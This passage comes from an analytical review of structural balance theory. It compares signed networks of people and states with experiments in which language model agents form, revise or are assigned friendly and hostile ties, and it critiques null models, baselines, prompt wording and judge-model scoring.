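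According to Vaccario and colleagues, the international system is closer to balance than networks with shuffled signs, but it has not moved steadily towards balance, and support for the theory varies between historical periods. Support also depends on how a tie is defined. A brief military confrontation and a decades-long rivalry are different kinds of hostility, and most pairs of countries are neither allied nor in open conflict. Vaccario and colleagues describe an analysis by Lerner in which the evidence supported balance for whether an existing interaction was friendly or hostile, but not for whether two actors would have a friendly or hostile interaction at all.

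### Why the null model changes the verdict

Shuffling signs treats everyone as equally friendly. If some people are more quarrelsome than others, this can create the appearance of balance.

Suppose a fifth of the agents in a large, complete network are quarrelsome. Two quarrelsome agents are enemies with probability 0.9, two easygoing agents with probability 0.1, and a mixed pair with probability 0.5. Nobody pays any attention to third parties. Overall, 26% of ties are hostile, and the triads come out as follows:

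| Triad | Expected after shuffling signs | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| + + + | 40.5% | 46.2% |
| + − − | 15.0% | 16.7% |
| + + − | 42.7% | 33.3% |
| − − − | 1.8% | 3.8% |

Only triads with exactly one hostile tie are rarer than expected, as clustering balance predicts, but differences in temperament produce the whole pattern. A null model that keeps each agent's number of friends and enemies would predict the actual share of each type of triad, so a test against it would correctly show no balance.

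Differences in temperament can also hide structural balance by producing extra triads of three enemies, which can cancel out a tendency to avoid such triads. Gallo and colleagues found signs of this when they applied different null models to several stages of the Pardus network. They defined friendly and hostile ties more broadly than Szell and colleagues had.

| What the null model keeps | + + + | + − − | + + − | − − − | Which theory it favours |
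|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total numbers of friendly and hostile ties | more than expected | more | more | more | neither |
| The same totals, and who has a tie with whom | more | near chance | fewer | near chance | clustering balance |
| Each player's numbers of friends and enemies, and who has a tie with whom | more | more | fewer | fewer | structural balance |

The first null model is uninformative because it moves the ties at random. Friends of friends tend to meet, so real networks contain many more triads of every kind than these randomized ones. The second model keeps the ties in place but gives each one the same chance of being friendly. The third also accounts for differences between players by preserving, on average, each player's numbers of friends and enemies.

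Relations between states also fit structural balance under the third null model, but much less clearly. Both kinds of unbalanced triad were rarer than expected in all 13 periods, although the differences were generally too small to rule out chance. Many alliances last for decades, so the 13 periods are not independent tests.

The apparent number of camps also depended on the null model. Gallo and colleagues divided the countries into between two and ten groups and measured how many ties were friendly between groups or hostile within them. Two groups always fit best when the null model allowed for differences between countries, but never when it did not. In the latter case, the number of groups made little difference.

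Gallo and colleagues also tested three gene networks, in which a positive tie means that one gene activates another and a negative tie means that one gene inhibits another. These networks tended to be less balanced than expected by chance, so the methods do not find balance everywhere.

Hao and Kovács (2023), in *Proper network randomization is key to assessing social balance*, independently reached a similar conclusion. They built an artificial network of 3,000 people divided into two camps, with only friendly ties inside the camps and only hostile ties between them. They did not detect structural balance when they compared this network with versions whose signs had been shuffled. When the randomization also preserved each person's numbers of friends and enemies, they detected balance in the artificial network and in four real ones: Slashdot, Epinions, a network of Bitcoin traders and the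 US House of Representatives.

How researchers count triads can matter as much as which null model they use. Hao and Kovács shuffled signs on Slashdot, as did Leskovec and colleagues, but the two studies disagreed about two of the four kinds of triad. Vaccario and colleagues traced the disagreement to pairs of users who had marked each other. Leskovec and colleagues had counted each such pair as two ties, so they counted some groups of three several times and got 1,508,105 triads. Counting each group once gives 579,565, and both disputed kinds of triad then change from rarer than expected to more common than expected.

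Across these studies, the triad of three mutual enemies most often contradicts structural balance. It is sometimes more common than expected, sometimes close to chance, and consistently rare only after accounting for differences in friendliness. Heider had doubts about this triad in 1946. The finding that people rarely have two friends who are enemies is much more robust.

### From triads to whole networks

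Vaccario and colleagues reviewed the field and concluded that the evidence is "strongest for local triadic stability and weakest for system-wide balance". Support for balance is strongest where relationships are mutual and people can adjust them. Repeated surveys of classrooms, religious communities and sports organisations, for example, show tendencies towards both balanced triads and factional splits.

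*Multilevel Structural Evaluation of Signed Directed Social Networks based on Balance Theory* (2020) also found that balance at one level, whether triads, subgroups or the whole network, does not guarantee balance at another. Its networks, which ranged from college students to Bitcoin traders, were considerably, though not fully, consistent with the theory. To assess subgroups, the study looked for the division into two groups with the fewest misplaced ties, meaning negative ties within a group or positive ties between groups. This method measures how well two groups fit a network, but does not test whether another arrangement would fit better.

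In *Mesoscale structures in signed networks*, Zhang, Boichak and colleagues (2025) looked for groups in 24 networks, 18 of them social or political, without assuming that friendly ties would fall within groups and hostile ties between them. In the most common dominant pattern, both friendly and hostile ties were concentrated within groups. They suggest this is because people make both friends and enemies among those they encounter. They found such unbalanced groupings even in networks where most triads were balanced. Methods that search for balanced groups can miss these groupings, and may report opposing camps even in random networks.

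Balanced triads guarantee at most two camps only in a complete network, where every pair of people has a tie. Most pairs in a large network have no tie, so it can contain more than two camps even if all its triads are balanced.

### What a fair comparison with agents would require

The balanced shares of 91–94% on the three websites are a poor target for language model agents. They come from networks of thousands of people in which about four links in five were positive. A group of five agents could exceed them if all its ties were positive. It would be more informative to compare how far agents and people each exceed a null model, and to report triads with negative ties separately.

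That null model should allow some agents to be friendlier than others, especially when a group mixes different language models or personalities. But in small groups, preserving each agent's exact numbers of friends and enemies leaves few or no other arrangements for comparison. With three agents, these numbers determine who is friends with whom. With five, a perfect split into a pair and a trio is one of seven arrangements that give each agent the same number of friends as in the split. One such group is weak evidence of balance, because a random choice among the seven would produce the split about 14% of the time.

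Experimenters can avoid this problem by putting the same agents in many different groups. This would show how friendly each agent usually is, and so how much balance to expect if agents ignored third parties. Researchers can rarely do this with people, and never with states.

Comparing these networks with networks of agents also requires ties that mean the same thing. A vote on a Wikipedia candidate is a public evaluation, while an enemy listing in Pardus is usually one-sided. Neither is the same as an agent's private rating of a partner it has to work with. In surveys, asking people whom they dislike is sensitive, and the wording affects their answers. The number of ties can also differ, because a network is complete if every agent must rate every other, whereas people can avoid those they dislike and leave no tie to record.

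The best comparison would put people and agents in the same scenario, with the same group size, information about who likes whom, and opportunities to make, drop or reverse ties. The group experiment by Galesic and colleagues is closer to this design than any of the large-network studies, because it followed small groups as their relationships changed.

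## Three language models told who likes whom

Cisneros-Velarde tested language model agents for structural balance in a minimal setting. An agent reads in a prompt who currently likes whom, then answers whether its own tie to another agent will now be positive or negative. This process repeats, and the agents never talk, trade or compete.

The experiment used two versions of Meta's Llama 3, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral AI. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training. All three models date from 2023 or 2024 and are far weaker than the best models of 2026. Every agent in a group ran on the same model, and none had a personality or any memory of earlier rounds. The figures below come from the second of the paper's three versions, dated March 2025.

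### The prompts

Suppose agent A is revising its tie to B, and C is the third agent. In the homophily settings, the prompt gives A three facts:

- A's current tie to B
- B's tie to C
- A's tie to C

It then asks whether A's new tie to B will be negative or positive. If A likes both B and C but B dislikes C, balance predicts that A will turn against B.

In the influence settings, C's tie to A replaces the third fact. A learns what B thinks of C and what C thinks of A, but not what C thinks of B. In the influence update described earlier, A judges B by what A's friends and enemies think of B, so the results labelled "influence" do not test that update.

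Cisneros-Velarde worded the ties as a "relationship" with another individual, an "appraisal" of them or an "opinion" of them. Combining these three wordings with two kinds of prompt gave six settings for each model.

Ties could be one-sided, so a group of three agents had six ties and 2⁶ = 64 possible starting states. Cisneros-Velarde ran each setting ten times from each state, for 640 runs per setting. In each of ten rounds, all three agents revised both of their ties simultaneously, using the signs from the previous round. A run counted as balanced if, after the last round, the two ties between each pair of agents had the same sign and the group met either structural or clustering balance.

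### What to compare the scores with

The paper gives no baseline, but we can calculate one from the 64 starting states. Eight of them have only mutual ties. Four of these are structurally balanced, and a fifth, in which all ties are hostile, meets only clustering balance. If no agent ever changed a tie, 5/64 of the runs, or 7.81%, would count as balanced. Agents that answered by flipping a coin would score the same on average.

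For comparison, agents that always followed the balance rule under the homophily prompt would be applying the simplified homophily update described earlier, which makes all ties mutual after one round. If the triad were still unbalanced, the next round would reverse all three signs and balance it. Every run would end balanced, with a quarter all friendly and three quarters split into two camps.

The influence prompt makes balance much harder to reach. When A revises its tie to B, it sees only the ties from A to B, from B to C and from C to A, which form a loop. The other three ties form a loop in the opposite direction, and no prompt shows ties from both loops. A therefore cannot respond to how B regards it. Agents that followed the balance rule perfectly would settle each loop into one of four patterns, but the two loops would match in only a quarter of the runs.

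The first three rows of the table give these baselines. In the other rows, the figures in the "balanced" column come from Cisneros-Velarde, and the last three columns combine them with the paper's breakdown of the balanced triads. All figures are percentages of runs.

| Agents | Wording | Prompt | Balanced | All friendly | Two camps | All hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent changes a tie | any | either | 7.81 | 1.6 | 4.7 | 1.6 |
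| Perfect balance rule | any | homophily | 100 | 25.0 | 75.0 | 0 |
| Perfect balance rule | any | influence | 25 | 6.3 | 18.8 | 0 |
| Llama 3 70B | relationship | homophily | 76.56 | 76.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3 70B | relationship | influence | 87.5 | 87.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3 70B | appraisal | homophily | 100 | 65.6 | 34.4 | 0 |
| Llama 3 70B | appraisal | influence | 54.69 | 54.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3 70B | opinion | homophily | 18.75 | 4.7 | 14.1 | 0 |
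| Llama 3 70B | opinion | influence | 26.88 | 15.2 | 11.7 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | relationship | homophily | 5.63 | 5.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | relationship | influence | 25.62 | 1.6 | 24.1 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | appraisal | homophily | 44.22 | 31.7 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | appraisal | influence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | opinion | homophily | 98.44 | 92.2 | 0 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | opinion | influence | 56.25 | 56.3 | 0 | 0 |
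| Mistral | relationship | influence | 9.38 | 3.1 | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| Mistral | appraisal | homophily | 23.44 | 1.6 | 0 | 21.9 |
| Mistral | appraisal | influence | 7.81 | 1.6 | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| Mistral | opinion | homophily | 10.94 | 3.1 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| Mistral | opinion | influence | 7.81 | 1.6 | 4.7 | 1.6 |

The table has no row for Mistral on relationships with homophily because none of its answers there were usable. Its answers were that the new relationship would be "uncertain" or that there was not enough information to determine it.

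### Mistral mostly stayed where it started

In two of its five settings, Mistral's score was exactly 5/64, which is what would result if nothing changed. The balanced runs in those settings were also spread evenly across the five balanced patterns, as the starting states are. The two scores are therefore no evidence that Mistral moved towards balance. It may still have changed some ties, because it sometimes answered "neutral" although the prompt forbade it, and a group with a neutral tie could not count as balanced.

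Mistral's highest score, 23.44%, is equivalent to 15 of the 64 starting states ending in balance, and in 14 of those 15 all three agents ended up hostile to one another. Structural balance excludes that outcome, so without it the score would be 1/64, lower than the 4/64 at the start.

Cisneros-Velarde concludes that all three models can achieve social balance, though Mistral achieves only the clustering kind. For Mistral, this means little more than that some of its groups were balanced at the end, and most of those could have been balanced from the start.

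### Ten runs that were nearly one

Of the 15 scores other than 0% and 100%, 11 are whole multiples of 1/64. If the ten runs from each starting state had been independent, only one or two such scores would be expected. This suggests that all ten runs from a given starting state usually ended the same way.

The likely reason is that Cisneros-Velarde set the models' temperature to zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word. At zero, the model always picks the most probable word, so the same prompt nearly always gets the same answer. The remaining variation usually comes from how the hardware carries out the calculations.

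Each setting also has only 48 distinct prompts, because three signs can combine in eight ways and the agents' numbers can be assigned in six. Most of the 38,400 answers in a setting are therefore answers to repeated prompts, and the 640 runs contain little more information than 64 would.

The wording of the prompts is a larger source of uncertainty than the number of runs, so more runs of the same prompts would not help much. With homophily, Llama 3 70B reached balance in 76.56% of runs for relationships, 100% for appraisals and 18.75% for opinions. Llama 3 8B reached it in 5.63%, 44.22% and 98.44%. "Appraisal" and "opinion" mean nearly the same thing here, but replacing the first with the second lowered the 70B model's score by over 80 percentage points and more than doubled the 8B model's. A person's choice of allies would not normally depend on which of these words was used.

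### Friendliness and real camps

Llama 3 70B never ended with three mutual enemies. Cisneros-Velarde finds it remarkable that only this model, the largest, strictly achieved structural balance. But in three of its six settings, every balanced run ended with all the agents as friends. Agents following the balance rule would have split into two camps three times as often as they all became friends.

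A general tendency to answer "positive" would explain these results more simply. If each of the six ties independently ended positive with probability 0.9, all six would be positive in 53% of groups, making those groups balanced. Fewer than one group in 1,000 would have two camps. Scores of 77% and 88% would require probabilities of about 0.96 and 0.98.

Llama 3 70B also broke up existing camps. In three of the starting states, two friends share an enemy and all ties are mutual. These groups are already balanced, so under balance theory they should stay as they are. Yet none of the model's runs from those three states ended with two camps.

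The best evidence for balance comes from Llama 3 70B with appraisals and homophily. All 640 runs ended balanced, about a third with two camps. The number of starting states that lead to two camps increased from 3 to 22. An agent that ignored C could only keep its tie to B, reverse it or give a fixed answer, and none of these would produce that increase, so the model was evidently using information about third parties. It also leaned towards friendliness, since 42 starting states led to an all-friendly group, compared with 16 under the balance rule.

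Even here, the agents' numbers affected the result. The 64 starting states are symmetric across the three agents, so if the numbering had no effect, each agent would be the outsider equally often. Instead, agent 1 was the outsider in 12 of the 22 cases, agent 2 in 6 and agent 0 in 4.

The effect was extreme with Llama 3 8B. In the relationship setting with influence, 24.1% of runs ended in two camps, always with agents 0 and 1 as friends and agent 2 as their enemy. With appraisals and homophily, the outsider was always agent 0. These groups satisfy structural balance, but balance cannot explain why the same agent was always left out. The model was probably reacting to the agents' numbers or to the order in which the prompt mentioned the agents. Giving the agents random names in each round would show how much of the result depends on this.

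In five of the 17 settings, two-camp groups were more common than in the starting states. In two of those five, the same agent was always the outsider.

### Stability and stuck groups

Cisneros-Velarde also measured how often a group that started balanced had the same signs after ten rounds. This happened in 46.67% of runs for Llama 3 70B, 16.67% for Llama 3 8B and 84% for Mistral. Agents following the structural balance rule would score 80%, because the runs cover all five balanced patterns equally and these agents would keep the four structurally balanced patterns but change the one with three enemies.

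Mistral scored higher than this because it kept three-enemy groups too. Its stability is a sign of inertia rather than a preference for balance. In 3,193 of its 3,200 runs, including those that started unbalanced, no tie changed during the last five rounds.

Llama 3 70B usually settled as well, with no changes over the last five rounds in 92.19% of runs. But only about 61% of its runs ended balanced, so at least 1,208 of its 3,840 runs must have settled into an unbalanced state. Heider expected unbalanced relations to create pressure for change, but there was no sign of it in these groups.

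Llama 3 8B was still changing ties late in about half of its runs. Its scores therefore depend partly on when the experiment stopped, and a group counted as balanced after round ten might not have been balanced after round nine or eleven. Cisneros-Velarde attributes continuing changes to randomness in the models, but when all agents revise their ties at once, a group can also alternate between states indefinitely without any randomness.

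### Explanations that mention dissonance

The prompts asked each agent to justify its answer, and some of the justifications sound like social psychology. Cisneros-Velarde searched the justifications for terms associated with balance theory, including "cognitive dissonance", the discomfort of holding conflicting attitudes.

In the appraisal setting with homophily, where Llama 3 70B always reached balance, 13.8% of its answers contained the word "dissonance". One of these answers came from an agent that liked two others and had learned that the first disliked the second. The agent described a conflict between its attitudes and turned against the first, as structural balance predicts. Llama 3 8B also used the word most often in this setting, in 4.1% of its answers, and Mistral never used it in any setting.

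These explanations are weak evidence of how the models chose their answers. The prompt for the Llama models included the instruction "State the appraisal first, and then provide an explanation." A language model writes its text in order, so it had already written the sign when it began the explanation. It may have been justifying an answer it had reached in some other way. With so few distinct prompts, thousands of mentions of "dissonance" could also be repeats of a few answers.

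The Llama models' outputs never mentioned dissonance in the relationship settings, although 76.56% and 87.5% of the Llama 3 70B runs there reached balance. All of those balanced groups were entirely friendly, so there may have been no reasoning about conflicting ties to report.

The models also misapplied the theory. "Social balance theory" appears by name in only three answers, all from Llama 3 70B and nearly identical. The agent liked individual 0, who disliked individual 1, who disliked the agent. Under structural balance, individual 0's dislike of someone hostile to the agent is a reason for friendship, but the agent turned against individual 0 and cited balance theory to justify it. Llama 3 8B did something similar in an influence setting, where two ties were already hostile and it made the third hostile too, "to maintain consistency and avoid cognitive dissonance." Clustering balance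 permits three hostile ties, but structural balance does not.

Some answers were not clearly positive or negative. Llama 3 70B sometimes answered that its new view would be "neutral or slightly negative", but the experiment recorded each view only as positive or negative. A change from warm approval to mild doubt could therefore count as a complete reversal.

### Groups of six and ten

Cisneros-Velarde repeated the experiment with six and ten agents. When an agent revised its tie to another, the prompt now listed the relevant ties for all the remaining agents, four in groups of six and eight in groups of ten. Each setting had only ten runs, and the starting ties were random, with positive and negative equally likely.

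With more agents, luck and inertia can no longer explain balance. Six agents have 30 one-way ties, and the chance that random signs meet even clustering balance is about one in five million. Any balanced group must therefore have moved there. What it moved to is less clear, as the totals across settings show:

| Model | Agents | Runs | Balanced | All friendly | Two camps | Clustering balance only |
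|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 6 | 60 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 10 | 60 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6 | 60 | 16 | 0 | 1 | 15 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10 | 60 | 26 | 0 | 10 | 16 |
| Mistral | 6 | 40 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 26 |
| Mistral | 10 | 30 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 18 |

Of the 98 balanced groups, 78 met only clustering balance. Such a group has at least three camps, but a camp can be a single agent. The paper does not report the number or size of the camps, so these 78 groups could contain several alliances or consist entirely of mutual enemies.

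Universal hostility is the more likely explanation for most of them. It requires only that every agent keep answering "negative", whereas three or more alliances can form only if all the agents agree on who belongs to which. In the appraisal setting with homophily, Mistral's balanced groups of three were already overwhelmingly hostile, and nine of its ten groups of six reached clustering balance. Llama 3 8B reached only clustering balance in all 20 of its larger groups in the relationship setting with homophily. Ten different random starts at each size would probably be more likely to all end in the same hostile state than to all end in orderly factions. Counting the positive ties in each final network would show which explanation is right.

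The ten two-camp groups of Llama 3 8B are harder to explain. They all came from one setting, opinions with influence, in which every group of ten agents split into exactly two camps and no group of six reached any kind of balance. The model may have been reasoning about balance, or the numbering or order of the agents may have decided the split. The second explanation is plausible because this model always excluded the same agent in groups of three. If the same agents formed the same camps in all ten runs despite different starting ties, that would point to the numbering.

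Results from groups of three were thus a poor guide to larger groups. In the relationship setting with homophily, Llama 3 70B made 76.56% of its groups of three entirely friendly, but none of its larger groups reached balance. For Llama 3 8B in the opinion setting with homophily, the result fell from 98.44% of groups of three to one group of six and no groups of ten. References to dissonance also almost disappeared in the larger groups. Cisneros-Velarde suggests that the models may follow different rules when they have to weigh many relationships at once.

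*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) supports the idea that group size itself matters. In its experiments, the dynamics of language model groups changed nonlinearly with size and differed between models. Interaction could amplify the agents' individual biases, override them or create new ones. A model that is friendly in a group of three may therefore not be friendly in a group of ten.

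### Whether alignment training pushes ties towards one sign

In the March 2025 version, Cisneros-Velarde attributes balance to each model's pre-training, in which it learns to predict text, and to the alignment training that follows. One plausible explanation is that alignment pushes ties towards a single sign, friendly or hostile. In seven of the 16 three-agent settings where any group reached balance, every balanced group was either all friendly or all hostile.

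The experiment cannot show that alignment caused this. Cisneros-Velarde tested all three models only after they had been trained to follow instructions, and the models also differ in size and training data. Mistral's ties leaned towards hostility in its appraisal setting with homophily, which is the opposite of what training for agreeableness would suggest.

Research on a related question gives little reason to expect alignment training to have a consistent effect. The USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *How Language Models Form Social Impressions (and what that reveals)* compares models' social judgements with affect control theory, a sociological account of how people form impressions of one another from their roles and actions. Alignment training made some models' preferences more extreme and moved others further from the theory's predictions, and the changes were hard to predict.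 Alignment might therefore make one model friendlier and another more hostile.

The abstract of Cisneros-Velarde's January 2026 revision still reports that balance depends on the type of interaction, the update mechanism and the size of the group, but no longer attributes balance to pre-training and alignment. Testing the dropped claim would require giving the same prompts to one model before and after alignment training, and counting the positive answers as well as the balanced triads.

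## Five-agent teams in staged conflicts

In *Agent Sociodrama*, Qi, Zhang and Yoon (2026) let language model agents talk to one another, which Cisneros-Velarde's agents never did. They gave the agents personalities, something to disagree about and nine rounds in which to talk. Each run put five agents, all using the same model, into a hospital ethics review, an inheritance dispute, an adventurers' quest, a solar-farm negotiation or a demolition standoff. They ran each of six models five times in each scenario, for a total of 150 runs. Qi and colleagues conclude that the agents' relationships follow several patterns from human groups, including structural balance.

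### How the ties change

Each agent has a fixed persona that sets its role, traits and limits. Every round begins with a new event in the story. Before anyone speaks, each agent decides how urgent it is to speak, whom to address, and whether to do so in public or in private. The agents then speak in order of urgency, or stay silent.

A's tie to B consists of a favourability score from −1 to 1, a status (ally, neutral, rival or enemy) and a memory of notable events. A separate model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, acts as a judge and updates the tie. It reads A's traits, the current tie and what has just happened, and can change favourability by up to 0.3 at a time. The new score then determines the status:

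- At 0.55 or above, B becomes an ally.
- At −0.10 or below, B becomes a rival.
- At −0.50 or below, B becomes an enemy.
- Between −0.10 and 0.55, the status stays as it was.

A rival whose favourability rises from −0.2 to 0.5 therefore remains a rival. The judge can override these thresholds after a major event, such as a betrayal.

If B insults C in public, the judge can take the insult into account when it updates A's tie to B. But its input does not include A's tie to C, which would indicate whether the insult should anger or please A. Balance could still arise through what the agents say, because each agent reads its own ties before speaking. If A is friendly toward C, A might defend C, and the judge would see that reply. Reversing A's tie to C just before the insult would show whether this happens, but Qi and colleagues did not try it.

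### Balance in the five scenarios

Qi and colleagues measured balance from the statuses after the last round. They counted a pair as hostile only if each agent saw the other as a rival or enemy. Every other pair counted as friendly, even if both agents were neutral or only one was hostile. In the online game Pardus, where hostility was mostly one-sided, this rule would have counted most enmities as friendships.

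The first two columns below come from Qi and colleagues. The third follows from their means and standard deviations, because five agents can only have a balanced share of 0%, 30%, 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% or 100%. The last two columns use the earlier chance formula to give the share of friendly pairs that would produce the observed balance if agents ignored third parties, and the number of fully balanced runs expected at that share.

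| Scenario | Mean favourability | Balanced share | Fully balanced runs, out of 30 | Friendly pairs needed by chance | Fully balanced runs expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital review | 0.75 | 100% | 30 | 100% | 30 |
| Inheritance dispute | 0.55 | 95.7% | at least 26 | 98.5% | 26 |
| Quest | 0.49 | 78.7% | 12 | 92% | 12 |
| Solar-farm negotiation | 0.43 | 78.7% | 12 | 92% | 12 |
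| Demolition standoff | 0.23 | 71.7% | 9 | 88% | 8 |

The perfect score in the hospital review probably came from groups that had not split into camps. Even a split of one agent against the other four would make eight of the 20 one-way ties hostile, which is hard to reconcile with a mean favourability of 0.75.

In the other scenarios, chance could explain both the balanced shares and the number of fully balanced runs if enough pairs counted as friendly. In the quest and the negotiation, about one pair in twelve would have to be hostile. Qi and colleagues do not report how many pairs were hostile, but their generous definition of friendship makes a share that low plausible.

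Chance is a less plausible explanation for the balance in the standoff. Qi and colleagues also compared favourability within and between factions, using an index that falls below −1 when agents on average dislike the other side. The index averaged −2.25 in the standoff and was below −1 for all six models, though it was very unstable for Gemini. More than 12% of pairs may therefore have been hostile, in which case chance would produce less balance than the observed 71.7%. If 60% of pairs were friendly, for example, chance would produce only about 50%. The standoff may well contain more balance than chance would produce, but a simpler explanation than balance theory is available.

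### Factions supplied by the scenarios

Every scenario in *Agent Sociodrama*, including the standoff, defines two factions in advance, so agents that side with their own faction may just be following their assigned roles. An experimenter could test this by removing the factions or swapping their members while keeping the rest of the story. Historical simulations have a similar problem. In *War and Peace (WarAgent)* by Hua, Fan and colleagues (2023), agents play the countries of the two world wars, and a model may reproduce the real alliances it learned about in training.

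The standoff rarely ended in perfect balance, which is surprising because the scenario supplied two sides. GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek V4-Flash each reached it in four of five runs, and Grok 4.20 in one. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite never did. Claude's average balanced share was 54%, close to the 50% that coin flips would give.

A neutral agent could explain some of the low scores. Suppose that A and B are allies, C and D are allies, the two pairs are enemies, and E takes no side. Because neutral ties count as friendly, E counts as a friend of all four. The four triads that contain E and one agent from each side are then unbalanced, so only six of the ten triads (60%) are balanced. If E's neutral ties counted as missing, only the four triads among A, B, C and D would remain, and the group would score 100% because all four are balanced.

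All five of DeepSeek's negotiation runs scored exactly 60%. That fits either a neutral fifth agent or an otherwise friendly group in which one agent has negative ties with two others. Publishing the final sign of each tie would show which structure the runs reached.

Qi and colleagues calculated balance only for the final round, so they give no evidence that it increased during the runs. They did track favourability, which rose steadily in the milder scenarios and levelled off or fell in the more hostile ones. A rise in the balanced share would be informative only if it outpaced the growth in friendliness.

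Hostile ties often recovered. In the hospital review, 58.5% of the one-way ties that had turned hostile at some point were neutral or allied by the end, compared with only 18.9% in the standoff. Researchers could use these records for a better test by checking whether the ties that recovered were the ones whose recovery made triads balanced.

### Ties scored by a judge model

The agents read the relationship scores from the judge, GPT-4o, before they next speak, so the judge's assumptions about social life become part of the simulation. If its scores assume that people turn against a friend's enemies, they could push all six models towards that pattern. A second judge with different assumptions would help to separate the agents' behaviour from the judge's influence.

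To check the judge, Qi and colleagues asked 13 people to read 25 excerpts and say whether each relationship had improved, worsened or stayed the same. The raters often disagreed, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.288, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. At least seven raters gave the same answer for 21 of the relationship changes, and the judge matched that answer on 16 of them (76%). With so few items, the judge's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 89%.

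The judge was also more optimistic than the human raters, marking about 76% of relationship changes as improvements, compared with their 40% or so. Qi and colleagues argue that this does not affect their comparisons, because the same judge scored every run. That is a reasonable defence of the ranking of scenarios by mean favourability, but a weaker one of the balance results, because optimism could also change the level of balance expected by chance. If it raised the proportion of friendly pairs from 80% to 90%, the balanced share expected by chance would rise from 61% to 76%.

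The raters also judged only the direction in which a relationship changed. They did not check whether two agents were allies, neutral or enemies, the labels from which Qi and colleagues calculated balance. A judge can recognise that a relationship has worsened and still mislabel neutral agents as enemies, or enemies as neutral.

A judge's agreement with people also depends on which people it is compared with. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one model's scores for 1,600 text summaries with the ratings of two groups. The model's scores had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so they were not answering at random. A panel of three experts predicted those ratings no better than the model did. The study tested judgements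 of summaries rather than friendships, but its result is a reason to test social judgements on more than one group of raters.

Some evidence suggests that the judge's scores contain useful information. In a separate experiment, Qi and colleagues used them to diagnose four-agent teams and change the agents' personas. In a solar-farm negotiation, teams starting with four different personas reached efficient settlements in 48.6% of runs, compared with 27.8% when nobody tracked emotions and relationships. Starting from random personas, the figures were 44.4% and 36.1%. But the comparison version also made agents speak publicly in a fixed order, so the scores may not explain the whole difference. The scores could also help identify a struggling team even if the boundary between friendly and hostile ties were wrong.

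### What more runs can reveal

Five runs per condition is a small sample for judging which alliances a group tends to form. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026), Alisch, Murthy and colleagues ran a world of 50 agents ten times from identical starting conditions. The agents had personas and memories but no assigned goals, and could contact anyone through a public feed, private messages or group chats.

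In all ten worlds, the agents had broad contact early on, then settled into a few lasting pairs. The same pairs often re-formed in different worlds. Pairs that lasted in at least five worlds were 2.7 times as common as predicted by a null model that accounted for how sociable each agent was. This pattern was undetectable with only five worlds and did not appear clearly when Alisch and colleagues changed the personas or the model, so ten runs of one setup do not establish a general rule.

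Unlike the teams in *Agent Sociodrama*, these agents could also stop dealing with each other. Once a pair had stopped, it had only a 1.4% chance of resuming contact in any given hour. Alisch and colleagues recorded contact but not hostility, so their networks cannot show opposing camps. But their results suggest that some hostility in small staged groups may arise because the agents cannot leave.

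### Factions measured from votes and messages

Researchers can look for factions without a judge model. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026), groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents elected a leader or voted members out. The agents ran on model families from three to five developers. They shared a goal, and none gained anything by favouring its own family. In each round, every agent voted and sent a message to two others.

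Del Giudice and colleagues linked two agents more strongly the more often the recipient's next vote matched the sender's. They then looked for clusters in the network and compared them with the agents' families, using randomly shuffled family labels as a null model. Factions appeared in all 24 experiments (50 runs each) in which agents could see each other's family labels, and in none of the 12 without labels.

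Some of the 24 experiments gave agents false labels. The factions followed those labels, so shared labels could create factions without any underlying similarity between the models. *Agent Sociodrama* lacks this kind of control, which changes who appears to belong together while keeping the agents and the task the same.

The experiments do not test balance, because a link measures agreement, and a weak link is not necessarily hostile. They would be a useful test if they also measured hostility, because labels for three to five families could produce more than two hostile factions, which only clustering balance allows.

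Family membership also shaped cooperation in *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* by Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026). They simulated a village of 18 agents over 30 rounds, with two families of six and six agents without a family. When all the agents had the same skills, 34.2% of their proposals for dividing the work stayed within a family, and only 6.9% went between families. If agents had chosen recipients at random, these shares would have been about 20% and 24%. But Ji and colleagues assigned the families in advance, and the low share of proposals between families is clearer evidence of distance than of enmity.

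In *Experimental evidence on the emergent social network patterns of LLM-driven multi-agent system*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected data much better suited to testing balance. They ran nine simulations of 64 agents for 150 rounds each. A language model adjusted the ties between agents on a scale from −100 to 100, so the records distinguish friendship from hostility.

Chen and colleagues' analysis does not separate friendly ties from hostile ones. They defined a team's cohesion as the average strength of its ties regardless of sign, so a team of bitter enemies could score as highly as a team of close friends. They also found that agents with contacts in common were more likely to form a tie than a null model predicted, but they did not report whether the new ties were friendly or hostile. Counting the signs of the triads in the nine final networks would test balance on a much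 larger scale than a five-agent team allows.

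## Friendly and hostile relations written into the prompt

In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) fixed the agents' ties in advance by writing them into each agent's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before anything else. They then measured how well the group did at sharing a fishery or debating questions. In the experiments described so far, researchers instead watched agents form or revise their ties.

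Because the ties never change, these experiments cannot show whether agents move towards balance. They can help show whether balanced groups work better than unbalanced ones, or whether friendlier groups simply work better than hostile ones.

### A shared fishery

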